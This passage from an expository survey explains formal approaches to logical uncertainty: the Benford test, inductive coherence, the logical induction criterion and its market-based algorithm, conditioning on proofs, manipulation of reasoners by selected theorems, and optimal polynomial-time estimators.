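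Suppose a method assigns probability 1 to both "the program prints 7" and "the program prints 8" until the program finishes, then keeps 1 for the correct statement and changes the other to 0. The method can still be coherent in the limit, but its probabilities are useless before the program finishes, which is the only time they are needed. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) raise this objection to using coherence in the limit as a standard. They add that requiring probability 1 at step n for every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols does not help, since the method can still assign any probability to a theorem before reaching its proof.

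Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician working with MIRI, had proposed a way round this in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, the introduction to a series of forum posts from 2015. He wanted to judge a method by what it does if it runs forever, because one can prove theorems about that kind of behaviour. This test is too easy for a single provable sentence, because any machine that searches through all proofs will pass it. The questions therefore have to get harder as the machine gets more time. For example, one can ask at each step for the probability that a more remote digit of π is 7, and check whether the answers approach 1/10.

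### The Benford test

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015), Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues turned this idea into a definite problem. By Benford's law, the leading digit of many naturally occurring numbers is d with probability log10(1 + 1/d), so it is 1 with probability log10(2), or about 30.1%. The powers of 3 provably follow the law. The base-10 logarithm of 3^k is k × log10(3), and as k grows, the part after the decimal point spreads evenly between 0 and 1. The leading digit of 3^k is 1 exactly when that part is below log10(2).

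The Benford test uses powers of 3 that grow extremely fast, written 3↑ⁿ3. For n = 1, the number is 3^3 = 27. For n = 2, it is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. For n = 3, it is a tower of exponents with that many 3s, and its first digit will probably never be known. A method passes if the probability it assigns to "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1" approaches log10(2) as n grows, while its running time stays within a fixed bound that these numbers outgrow.

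A programmer could pass the test by typing in 0.30103. To rule out such tricks, Garrabrant and colleagues generalize it to every sequence of sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. They call a set of sentences an irreducible pattern with probability p if it meets these conditions:

- The set is infinite, and a program can quickly recognize its members.
- Every sentence in it is provable or disprovable. (The theory here is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.)
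- No quick program can pick out members that are true at a noticeably different rate. If a program W of K(W) bits selects sentences from the set, the share of true ones among the first m it selects must differ from p by less than c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m, where c is a constant for the whole set.

The allowance in the last condition shrinks by a factor of about nine as m goes from 10,000 to a million. If it shrank much faster, real coin tosses would violate the condition. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a coin decided which sentences were true, the result would almost surely be an irreducible pattern. The sequence of leading digits of 3↑ⁿ3 is only conjectured to be an irreducible pattern, but other fast-growing sequences could be used instead. A method passes the generalized test if its probabilities approach p on every irreducible pattern.

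### How the algorithm finds the right frequency

The algorithm that passes the test looks for a reference class, a group of similar sentences whose record indicates how likely the present one is. To give a probability to sentence number N, it tries each fraction 0/N, 1/N, 2/N and so on as a candidate P. For each candidate it considers pairs of short programs, X and Y, that both accept N. X stands for a proposed reference class, and Y for a possible subgroup in which the frequency might be different. Among the earlier sentences that both programs accept, the algorithm counts how many it can prove or refute in the time available. Let Q be that number and F the share of them that are true. The pair's score is the larger of two quantities:

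- K(X), the length of X in bits
- |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q))

A low score means that X is simple and P fits the record. For each P, the algorithm finds the lowest score over all X for each Y, then takes the highest of these scores. It returns the P for which this highest score is smallest.

To see why this works, let Z be a program that recognizes an irreducible pattern with probability p. By definition, the share of true sentences in any quickly selected part of the pattern is close to p. If P is also close to p, the score stays low whatever Y is, because the algorithm can always take X = Z. If P differs from p by, say, 0.1, consider Y = Z. Every X then picks out part of the pattern, where the frequency is close to p. The difference of about 0.1 is multiplied by √Q, which keeps growing, so the score eventually exceeds any fixed bound. A very long X does not help, since its length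 counts towards the score. For large N, only values of P close to p keep the score low.

The algorithm is impractical. Its running time is about N^4 times the time it allows for simulating each program, and for the millionth sentence it considers only programs up to about 20 bits long (with logarithms to base 2). The conference version, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), presents it as a demonstration that the property can be achieved even for a theory as powerful as ZFC.

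### Inductive coherence

The Benford test concerns frequencies. *Inductive Coherence* instead asks a method to respect logical relations between sentences before it can settle the sentences themselves. A sequence of sentences is quickly computable if a program can print the nth one in a time polynomial in n. Let M_n(A) be the probability that a method gives to A at step n. The method is inductively coherent if:

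- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- M_n(A_n) converges whenever the sequence A_1, A_2, ... is quickly computable and each sentence in it provably implies the next.
- M_n(A_n) + M_n(B_n) + M_n(C_n) tends to 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and, for each n, the theory proves that exactly one of A_n, B_n and C_n is true.

Most of the results follow from the last condition. Suppose A_n and B_n are provably equivalent for every n. Then exactly one of A_n, "not A_n" and a contradiction is true, and the same holds with B_n in place of the first A_n. The condition says that the probabilities in each triple have a sum that tends to 1. Subtracting the two sums shows that the difference between the probabilities of A_n and B_n tends to 0, even if the proofs of equivalence grow faster than exponentially. Similarly, the probabilities of a quickly computable sequence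 of theorems tend to 1. Coherence in the limit also follows, since a sequence may repeat the same sentence forever.

The definition excludes methods that keep giving 100% probability to each of two incompatible answers. For example, let A_n be the statement that the nth in a sequence of increasingly long calculations prints 7, and B_n the statement that it prints 8. The sum of their probabilities can exceed 1 at first, but any excess must tend to 0 as n grows, even if no calculation beyond the first few ever finishes.

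### Drawing programs instead of sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues obtain inductive coherence by changing one part of Demski's procedure. Garrabrant developed the change with Benja Fallenstein and Demski in 2014, according to his 2015 post *Asymptotic logical uncertainty a modification to the Demski prior*. Demski's procedure draws random programs, with short ones more likely, and reads each program's output as a list of sentences. It accepts the whole list if the list is consistent with the sentences already accepted, and otherwise discards the program.

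At step n, the computable version draws 2^n programs, runs each for 2^n steps, and searches proofs of length up to 2^n for contradictions. It also rejects a set of sentences if it finds another sentence such that adding either that sentence or its negation leads to a contradiction. This extra check ensures that once the procedure has drawn both a sentence and its negation, it accepts exactly one of them.

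Drawing programs helps because one short program can print an endless sequence of theorems. Suppose such a program is 20 bits long. Each draw produces it with a probability of at least 1 in 2^20, so it should come up about 32 times among the 2^25 draws at step 25. Once the search is long enough to expose the drawn programs that conflict with this one, the procedure accepts everything this program prints, including theorems whose proofs are far too long to find. Demski's original procedure would have to draw each of those theorems separately. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a later forum post, describes the key advance as giving some infinite computable sequences of sentences a positive probability as a whole.

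The guarantee is about the number of steps, but a single step can take an extremely long time. At step 5, the procedure uses 32 random strings of 32 bits each, so finding the exact probability by checking every case would mean checking 2^1024 combinations. Inductive coherence is therefore informative only about calculations or proofs that take even longer.

The new procedure may also be poor at learning from experience. *A problem with the modified Demski prior*, another forum post, argues that programs can learn from a series of observations only by making predictions that the observations could refute. Past observations cannot remove programs that make their first prediction about the present case, so these programs can outweigh the ones that have predicted well. The argument does not cover every kind of program, but the post calls an exception unlikely and says the original procedure probably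 has the same fault.

### Neither method does the other's work

An inductively coherent method need not assign probabilities that match the actual frequencies. Exactly one of the nine sentences "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is *d*", for *d* from 1 to 9, is true, so the method must eventually give them probabilities that add up to nearly 1. But it may give 1/9 to each, as Hacking's rules would also allow. *Inductive Coherence* acknowledges that there is likewise no reason to expect such a method to arrive at 10% for the digits of π.

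The Benford algorithm gets these frequencies right, assuming the conjecture, but nothing in its design makes its probabilities consistent with logical relations in general. Its probabilities for "the first digit is 1" and "the first digit is not 1" approach 30.1% and 69.9%. These limits add up to 1 because each sequence is an irreducible pattern in its own right. Outside such patterns, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation are not guaranteed to do so. The algorithm also gives each sentence a single probability that it never revises. One can still get a series of estimates for A by asking about later sentences with the same meaning, such as "not not A", then "not not not not A", and so on. The answers approach 1 if A is provable and 0 if it is disprovable. Garrabrant and colleagues could not say whether the answers converge if A is independent. They also left open whether any machine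 could pass the generalized test and converge to coherent probabilities along such chains.

In April 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* described this as the main remaining problem. By then, Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor had another method for frequencies, in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. It predicts the results of large computations from those of smaller ones, and may have to wait arbitrarily long for each result. During such a delay, a forecaster can make many related mistakes, and even an optimal forecaster's average regret (its average loss compared with the best available predictor) may not tend to 0. The algorithm therefore scores forecasters only on sparse, independent selections of their predictions. Its predictions converge to the best possible ones, but the bounds on how long this takes are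 very weak.

MIRI reported that the methods for frequencies did not seem to help with logical relations, or vice versa, and that the two solutions looked hard to reconcile. Five months later, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that probabilities handle both frequencies and logical relations if they meet a single requirement, that no efficient trader can exploit them.

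## Logical induction: prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Logical induction, a framework published by Garrabrant and colleagues in September 2016, treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. If she gives a sentence a probability of 50%, anyone may buy a share in it from her, or sell one to her, for 50 cents. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Someone should be able to make money from poor probabilities, and the framework turns this idea into a definition by specifying who may trade and how to count their winnings when no one yet knows which sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their framework closely resembles the work of Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, who in 2012 used a similar market to design a learning algorithm that bets on events.

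### Prices, proofs and possible worlds

A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. A "day" is a step of the calculation and may take any amount of time. Each list gives every sentence a rational price from 0 to 1. In the market constructed below, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any given day, so one can picture the reasoner filling in a spreadsheet one column at a time, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day.

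The spreadsheet separates what the reasoner already believes from what she could work out, because only a price she has written down counts as a belief. Most people know at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a much longer sum.

Proofs come from a deductive process, a slow computable procedure that adds proved theorems to a list day by day and never removes any. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to price sentences well before the list reaches them.

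Valuing a share in an unproved sentence requires considering both outcomes. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences. The only requirements for a world to be still possible on day n are that it makes every sentence on that day's list true and is consistent with the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not". Until the list includes "1+1=2", some possible worlds make that sentence false. Some also make both "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is an 8" true until the list rules this out.

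This is a very permissive notion of possibility, but a program can check it by using truth tables to find which combinations of truth values are still possible for any finite set of sentences. No program can always tell which combinations are consistent with PA. As the list grows, it rules out more worlds. If it eventually includes every theorem of PA, the worlds that remain are exactly the complete, consistent extensions of PA.

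### Traders and their net worth

A trader is a sequence of formulas, one for each day. The formula for day n takes the prices up to and including that day and gives the number of shares to buy in each of finitely many sentences, with negative numbers for sales. A trader is efficient if some program can output its formula for day n in time polynomial in n.

For example, a trader might use a formula that compares the prices of a sentence A and "not not A", then buy shares in the cheaper one and sell the same number in the more expensive one. The number of shares equals the price difference in dollars. If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 45, the trader buys 0.05 shares in A and sells 0.05 shares in "not not A". The two sentences have the same truth value in every possible world, so the shares cancel out and the trader keeps a quarter of a cent.

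Most trades carry some risk. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader who knows some arithmetic and doubts the market's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture places these orders:

| Sentence | Price | Order | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | 90¢ | buy 4 shares | $3.60 |
| 1+1≠2 | 5¢ | sell 3 shares | −$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98¢ | sell 1 share | −$0.98 |
| Total | | | $2.47 |

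The trader's net worth in a world is the value of its shares in that world minus what it paid for them. A trader that has sold a share owes $1 if the sentence is true. If "1+1≠2" is the negation of "1+1=2", there are four cases:

| 1+1=2 | Goldbach's conjecture | Value of shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | $4 | $1.53 |
| true | true | $3 | $0.53 |
| false | false | −$3 | −$5.47 |
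| false | true | −$4 | −$6.47 |

At first all four cases are possible, and the trader could be down by as much as $6.47. Once the deductive process lists "1+1=2", the last two cases are no longer possible. The trader is then certain to be at least 53 cents ahead, although nobody has settled Goldbach's conjecture.

### What counts as exploitation

On day n, a trader has one possible net worth for each world that is still possible that day, counting all its trades so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are unlimited.

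Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process lists the sentence on day 100. On day 99 the trader holds 99 shares, and in the worst possible world it has lost $49.50. From day 100 onwards every share is worth $1 in every possible world, so the trader's net worth is 50 cents for each share it has bought. It never had more than $49.50 at risk, and its gains grow without limit, by 50 cents a day, at the expense of the reasoner who set the price.

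The lower bound excludes traders that are merely gambling. If the market prices an independent sentence at 50 cents forever, a trader that buys one share a day will be $500 ahead after 1,000 days in some possible worlds and $500 behind in others. The possible gain and the possible loss both grow without limit, so this trader does not exploit the market.

A trader can exploit a market without buying a provable sentence. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, which costs $5. After the deductive process lists "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every possible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices don't change, it can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

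The gains that count toward exploitation need only be possible. Suppose the price of an independent sentence starts at 50 cents and halves each day. A trader that buys one share a day spends less than $1 in total. After n days its shares are worth n dollars in the worlds where the sentence is true, and no proof ever rules those worlds out. The trader therefore exploits the market, even though no proof will ever require anyone to pay it.

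### The criterion

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. The definition has not changed since 2016, and Levine's 2026 survey, *Math for AI Safety*, gives it in much the same terms. Levine suggests that a program that has read another program's code could use such prices to judge how likely the other program is to cooperate when it has not yet found a proof either way.

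The choice of polynomial time is partly for convenience. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, calls it "not crucial to the definition". With a stricter limit, such as n² steps, the market would have to withstand fewer traders. It could run faster but might miss patterns that only slower traders can detect.

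Yuan describes the criterion as a weak "no Dutch book" condition. A reasoner fails de Finetti's test if the bookie knows a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues note that Hacking and the philosopher Ellery Eells both called for a weaker test.

The logical induction criterion weakens the test by considering only efficient traders and tolerating any loss that stays finite. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a bookie who has calculated it can buy the 10-cent ticket from the first section every day, but his profit stays finite as long as the price eventually rises to $1. A trader can exploit the market only if it never stops making pricing mistakes and the trader has an efficient way to find them.

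One drawback of this tolerance is that the criterion does not constrain the prices on any particular day. A market can price "1+1=2" at zero for a million days and still be a logical inductor if it does well enough afterwards. The criterion also doesn't help the student in the first section, who had to choose a starting probability for one formula.

It does have consequences for infinite sequences of sentences, because any efficient method of spotting a pattern can become a trader. Suppose a market keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for larger and larger n. If about a tenth of these sentences are true, a trader that sells a share in each gains 20 cents a share on average. Or suppose a program produces pairs of sentences of which exactly one is true, and the prices of each pair add up to 80 cents. A trader that buys both gains 20 cents a pair, and can limit its risk by waiting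 for the deductive process to settle one pair before buying the next. The first trader corrects frequencies and the second enforces a logical relation. Earlier methods could not combine these two tasks.

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that they or earlier writers wanted from such a reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. The algorithm does not run efficiently or direct its effort towards the questions that matter for a decision. It also cannot confirm every universal law, because no computable method that is coherent in the limit can do so. They leave the remaining two properties open: sensible answers about what would follow if a theorem were false, and the proper use of old evidence for a new theory.

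In the discussion below Yuan's post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the five who developed the framework, argued that the criterion covers even mathematical intuition. If mathematicians have a procedure for guessing accurately before they have a proof, an efficient program could presumably use it to trade, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate as the guesses. The mathematician Mike Shulman had doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use can be written as two matching sequences of sentences that a program can list quickly. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but his argument requires only that the intuition lead to explicit predictions. It also assumes that a polynomial-time program can do what the mathematician does.

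### Why traders must respond continuously to prices

No efficient trader can exploit a market that satisfies the criterion, not even one whose trades depend on the prices the market is about to set. This makes the problem circular, because the right prices also depend on the trades.

A trader that buys one share in A if the price is below 60 cents and otherwise sells one will trade at every price. If A is a sentence about its own price, which a later section discusses, such a trader can even profit at every price.

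The framework therefore requires the number of shares to vary continuously with the prices. As Oscar Cunningham explained in a comment on Yuan's post, a trader with a threshold of 60% has to switch gradually from buying to selling over a small interval around 60%. For example, it could buy one share at 59 cents or less, sell one at 61 cents or more, and buy 100 × (0.6 − p) shares at a price of p dollars in between, where a negative number means selling and zero, at exactly 60 cents, means no trade.

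To ensure continuity, Garrabrant and colleagues allow only formulas built from prices and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, and dividing by a value that is at least 1. Dividing by a value that could reach zero would allow jumps. They interpret the requirement as a limit on how precisely a trader can respond to prices, since a small enough change in them has practically no effect on its trades. This restricts a trader little, because its formula can change from day to day and the interval around its threshold can be arbitrarily narrow.

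*Defensive forecasting* (Theorem 1) shows how continuity protects a forecaster in a simpler game. A player called Skeptic announces how much he would stake on an event at each possible probability, and the stake must vary continuously with the probability. Forecaster then announces a probability, and the event happens or does not. Forecaster can always choose a probability that prevents Skeptic's capital from growing, whatever happens. If Skeptic would bet on the event at some probabilities and against it at others, then by continuity he stakes nothing at some probability in between, and Forecaster announces that one. If Skeptic would bet on the event at every probability, Forecaster announces 100%, and if he would always bet against it, Forecaster announces 0%. In both cases, Skeptic's bet cannot win anything.

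### Setting prices for one day

The logical induction algorithm uses the same idea for many sentences at once. Suppose there is only one sentence and two traders. At a price of p dollars, one trader buys 2(0.6 − p) shares and the other buys 0.3 − p shares, where a negative amount means selling. Together they buy 1.5 − 3p shares, which is zero at p = 0.5. At that price the first trader buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so in effect they trade with each other. Whether the sentence turns out true or false, one gains 10 cents and the other loses 10 cents. The price is a weighted average of the traders' valuations, 0.6 and 0.3, with the first counted twice because that trader responds twice as strongly to the price.

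The demand for one sentence can depend on the prices of all the others, so the algorithm cannot set each price separately. The possible prices of k sentences form a k-dimensional cube. The proof that suitable prices exist uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous function from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The proof applies the theorem to a function that adds to each price the number of shares of that sentence the traders would buy at the current prices, then changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

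A point that this function leaves unchanged gives the prices we need. For each sentence, one of three things is true there:

- The traders' total demand is zero.
- They want to buy, but the price is already $1.
- They want to sell, but the price is already 0.

Nobody can profit from buying at $1 or selling at $0, so the traders as a group cannot gain in any world at these prices.

The theorem does not give a way to find the point. In the example with two traders, the function maps p to 1.5 − 2p, cut off at 0 and 1. Applying it repeatedly from 0.4 gives 0.7, 0.1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and never reaches 0.5. The exact prices may also be irrational, which the definition of a market forbids.

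The algorithm therefore searches through all lists of fractional prices and accepts the first one at which the traders' combined gain on day n is at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in every world. Because there are finitely many sentences, it has to check only finitely many combinations of true and false. In the example, at a price of 45 cents the traders together buy 0.15 shares, which gains them 8.25 cents if the sentence is true. The algorithm could accept this price on day 3, when the limit is 12.5 cents, but not on day 4, when it is 6.25 cents. Since the traders' formulas are continuous, some list of fractions close enough to the exact solution always passes the test. The daily limits add up to less than $1 however many days pass, so the group can never gain more than that.

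### Giving each trader a budget

The prices above keep the traders from profiting as a group, but a clever trader could still win repeatedly from a foolish one while the total stayed at zero. The first trader in the example wins this way if the sentence is true. The algorithm prevents this from going on for ever by limiting how much each trader can lose.

To enforce a budget of b dollars, the algorithm checks before each day's trade whether the trader's net worth has ever been −b or lower in a world that was possible at the time. If so, it cancels all further trades. Otherwise, it scales down the day's trade just enough that the total loss can't exceed b in any world that is still possible. For example, if a trader with a budget of $5 has already lost $3 in some possible world, and its next trade would lose another $4 there, the algorithm halves the trade. A trader whose possible losses always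 stay below b is unaffected.

### Combining all traders into one firm

The algorithm must still deal with every efficient trader at once. There are infinitely many, and no program can always tell whether another program runs in polynomial time. The algorithm therefore goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for as many steps as the paired polynomial allows and treats it as making no trade if it has not produced a valid formula by then. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and nothing else.

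The algorithm combines these traders into a single trader, the trading firm. Trader number k joins on day k, in versions with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The algorithm multiplies the trades of the version with a budget of b dollars by 1/2^(k+b). Each trader has infinitely many versions, but budgets larger than anything the trader could have lost so far have no effect, so the algorithm can add up those versions in a single term.

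The whole procedure for day n is then:

1. Add trader number n to the firm.
2. Write down the formula of each active trader for the day, and apply the budgets.
3. Add up the results with their weights to get one formula for the firm.
4. Search for prices at which this formula gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world.
5. Take these prices as the day's probabilities, with 0 for every sentence that the firm does not trade.

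This is not circular, because the firm commits to a formula before the algorithm chooses the prices. The algorithm can also run for far longer than any trader.

The search for prices does not use proved theorems, which affect the market only through the budgets. For example, suppose the two traders who value a sentence at 60 and 30 cents have equal weight, and the deductive process has already listed the sentence, so that it is true in every possible world. At a price of 50 cents, the second trader loses 10 cents a day. After ten days it has lost $1, and the version with a budget of $1 stops trading. The remaining versions have half the original weight in total, and the price moves to 54 cents. When the second trader has lost $2, its weight halves again and the price moves to about 57 cents. The price keeps rising towards 60 cents, the most that the first trader will pay. Only traders with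 higher valuations can push it further, towards $1.

### Why defeating the firm defeats every trader in it

Suppose some efficient trader exploited the market. It would be on the list, say as number k, and its possible losses would always be less than b dollars for some whole number b. The version of it with a budget of b dollars would make the same trades from day k onwards, and the firm would include that version with a weight of 1/2^(k+b).

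The rest of the firm cannot cancel out the exploiting trader's gains. A version with a budget of b dollars and a weight of 1/2^(k+b) can lose at most b/2^(k+b) dollars of the firm's money. These losses total at most $2 over all traders and budgets. If the exploiting trader gains G dollars in some possible world, the firm gains at least G/2^(k+b) − 2 dollars in that world. As G grows without limit, so does the firm's gain. But the prices keep the firm's gain from exceeding $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market. This proves the main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

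The argument also gives a limit on each trader's gain. Since G/2^(k+b) − 2 is at most 1, G is at most 3 × 2^(k+b). If trader number 3 never risks as much as $2, it can gain no more than $96 after it joins. For trader number 100 with the same budget, the limit is about 1.5 × 10^31 dollars. The criterion requires only that the limits be finite, but the second is too large to offer any protection over a period that matters in practice. Because the order of the list is arbitrary, a useful pattern may correspond to a trader far down it.

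### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues did not work out the algorithm's running time. They chose their definitions to make the proofs clear, and they call the running time "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions.

The search can require a lot of computation even in a small case. If the firm trades ten sentences and the search considers only prices in whole cents, there are 101^10, or about 10^20, possible price lists. The algorithm may have to test each of them against 1,024 combinations of true and false. Whole cents also soon become too coarse, because by day 20 the firm is allowed to gain only about a ten-thousandth of a cent. A more efficient search could replace this one without affecting the proof, which requires only that the algorithm find suitable prices.

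Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time a logical inductor spends on each day's prices and the number of days it needs to reach good ones, but they leave measuring it to others. They prove that, for every logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, no program can take any theorem and any margin, such as 1%, and calculate a day after which the theorem's price will stay within that margin of 100%.

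Suppose there were such a program. We could then find out whether a given sentence A is a theorem by running two searches side by side, one for a proof of A and the other for a day on which the price of A is too low, given the deadline that the program calculated for some margin. If A is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If A is not a theorem, its price approaches a limit below 1, as Garrabrant and colleagues also prove, so the second search eventually succeeds. We would therefore always get an answer, which is impossible because no program can decide which sentences are theorems of such a theory.

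Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that their algorithm is of theoretical interest but impractical.

### A working implementation

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a free package that runs the algorithm on toy problems. It was written to accompany a guide for software engineers and favors simplicity over speed. It follows the published construction, except that the user supplies a trader at each step, along with a sentence to treat as true from then on, rather than having the package go through all possible programs. Its prices therefore account only for the traders the user has chosen.

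The package includes an example that makes two updates. After the first, "the sky is blue" has a price of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a price of 0, although the first sentence implies the second. After the second, the two prices have swapped. The criterion allows any prices for a finite number of days, so neither result shows a fault in the program.

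## Other ways to learn logic: conditioning on proofs, average-case estimates and heuristic arguments

A logical inductor updates its probabilities through trading, without applying Bayes' theorem to proofs. When the deductive process lists a new theorem, some traders lose money, others gain influence, and the prices change. Other researchers started from more familiar ideas. Some treat a proof as evidence, some score estimates over a large set of questions, and some try to formalize the rough arguments that number theorists already use.

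### Treating a proof as evidence

Hacking's laws of 1967 mainly describe how a person's beliefs should fit together at one moment. In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber extended the approach to learning. He treats "T entails E" as a sentence that has its own probability and that the reasoner need not analyze. Almost his only requirement is that anyone certain of both T and "T entails E" also be certain of E. A reasoner who finds a proof then conditions on that sentence.

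Garber wanted to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers had known for decades about an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit when Einstein derived it from general relativity in 1915. Because the shift was already certain, conditioning on it could not change the theory's probability, but the derivation was new information. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 0.3, and expects such a derivation to exist with probability 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.2 if it is false. Learning of the derivation raises the theory's probability to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%.

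Pettigrew describes this kind of learning in terms of worlds. A world is personally possible for someone if nothing she has observed, proved or otherwise worked out has excluded it. Some of these worlds are logically impossible. A person who has never met Euclid's proof may still allow for a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only finitely many primes. When she follows the proof, she discards that world and rescales the rest, as she would after an observation. A Dutch book convicts her of irrationality only if it loses money in every world she has not yet excluded. (Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo proposed a different repair in 2021. According to their abstract on PhilArchive, a single state of mind contains several sets of probabilities, each tied to particular choices.)

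### Misleading a reasoner with true theorems

Conditioning on implications often has sensible effects. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Suppose a student who hasn't seen the proof gives the axiom a probability of 0.8, and gives the paradox a probability of 0.2 if the axiom is true. Conditioning on the implication removes the worlds in which the axiom is true and the paradox false, which had a probability of 0.64. This leaves 0.16 for worlds in which the axiom is true and 0.2 for worlds in which it is false, so the axiom's probability falls to 0.16/0.36, or about 44%. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* compares this to losing faith in an axiom because of its strange consequences.

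In general, learning that A implies B multiplies a reasoner's odds on A by the probability it gave B assuming A. Demski's *All mathematicians are trollable* shows that someone who chooses which theorems to reveal can use this to push the reasoner's probability for A as low as they like. They need an endless supply of theorems of the form "A implies B" where the reasoner gives B a probability of at most 1/2 assuming A.

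There is always another such theorem if the reasoner's probabilities are computable. Suppose there were none. Then B would have probability above 1/2, assuming A, whenever "A implies B" was a theorem. A program could then answer "yes" to a sentence B if its probability, assuming A, is above 1/2, and "no" otherwise. If B is a theorem, so is "A implies B", and the program answers "yes". If "not B" is a theorem, so is "A implies not B". Then "not B" has probability above 1/2, assuming A, so B has less than 1/2 and the program answers "no".

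No program can do this, because there is a diagonal sentence D that states "the program answers 'no' to D". If the program answers "no", the calculation can be verified in PA, so PA proves D and the answer should have been "yes". If it answers "yes", PA refutes D and the answer should have been "no". The manipulator therefore only has to list theorems of the form "A implies B" and calculate the reasoner's probabilities until it finds a suitable theorem.

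Each of these theorems at least halves the odds on A. The reasoner's new probabilities are computable too, so the manipulator can repeat the search. Ten theorems take A from even odds to 1 in 1,025 or lower. The manipulator can then switch to surprising consequences of "not A", each of which at least doubles the odds on A, and push it back up. If A is independent, no proof ever ends the game, and everything the reasoner has been told is true. (The argument assumes that she never gives probability 0 to something the revealed theorems leave open.)

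Garber's reasoner does not fit this calculation exactly, because his rules don't specify how likely "A entails B" is if A is false. Demski had hoped for some protection of this kind, but he reports in *An Untrollable Mathematician* that a reasoner who conditions on a sentence's provability, instead of on the sentence itself, can still be manipulated. In a follow-up, *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he calls the coherence condition behind those updates a "highly questionable" model of bounded rationality.

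### A prior that resists manipulation

In 2018 Sam Eisenstat found a prior that can be updated by Bayes' theorem but that the manipulator can't exploit. Like Demski's 2012 prior, it builds a theory from randomly drawn sentences, but it rejects a sentence only if truth tables alone show that it contradicts the earlier ones. Every sentence A has some chance μ(A) of being drawn.

The important change is that the reasoner conditions on each theorem she is shown by treating it as the latest draw, so her new probabilities are those of a process that starts with that theorem on the list. However many consequences of A she has seen, the next draw has at least a μ(A) chance of being A and at least a μ(not A) chance of being "not A". If μ gives A 1% and "not A" 0.5%, the probability of A stays between 1% and 99.5% until the revealed theorems settle it.

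Her beliefs also converge, provided that every theorem eventually appears. Even if each draw has only a 1% chance of being "A" or "not A", the chance that a thousand draws leave A undecided is below 1 in 20,000. Some large finite set of sentences will almost certainly contain all thousand draws. Once the manipulator has revealed every logical relation within that set, theorems about other sentences can hardly change her probability for A.

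However, the protection is uneven. Since μ adds up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a μ of 1% or more, and nearly all sentences have bounds so wide that they exclude almost nothing. One commenter on the illustrated version objects that infinite families of very similar sentences cannot all get useful bounds. Another calls the escape "a bit cheaty", because the reasoner always expects the next sentence to come from the same fixed distribution. Even after seeing a thousand theorems selected to discredit A, she learns nothing about the person selecting them. Nobody can manipulate logical induction in this way, and Demski himself continued to call it the gold standard.

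### Scoring estimates over a population of questions

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, offers a way to judge probabilities without checking whether a reasoner updated correctly. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, introduces this approach with a bet about a license plate number, 7614829. A friend bets at 10 to 1 that the number is composite. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime. This one is odd, which doubles the chance that it is prime, and it is not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and 5/4. The chance is then about 22%, so accepting the bet has an expected gain of $1.42 for each dollar at risk.

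The number is 271 × 28,099, so the bet loses. To explain why 22% was still a good estimate, Kosoy considers the whole population of questions from which this one came. A problem consists of yes-or-no questions and a probability distribution over them for each size k. An estimator's error at size k is the average of (estimate − truth)², where truth is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If 22% of the questions have the answer "yes" and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, always answering 22% gives an error of 0.172, while always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25.

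An optimal polynomial-time estimator P runs in polynomial time and satisfies, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

error of P at size k ≤ error of Q at size k + ε(k),

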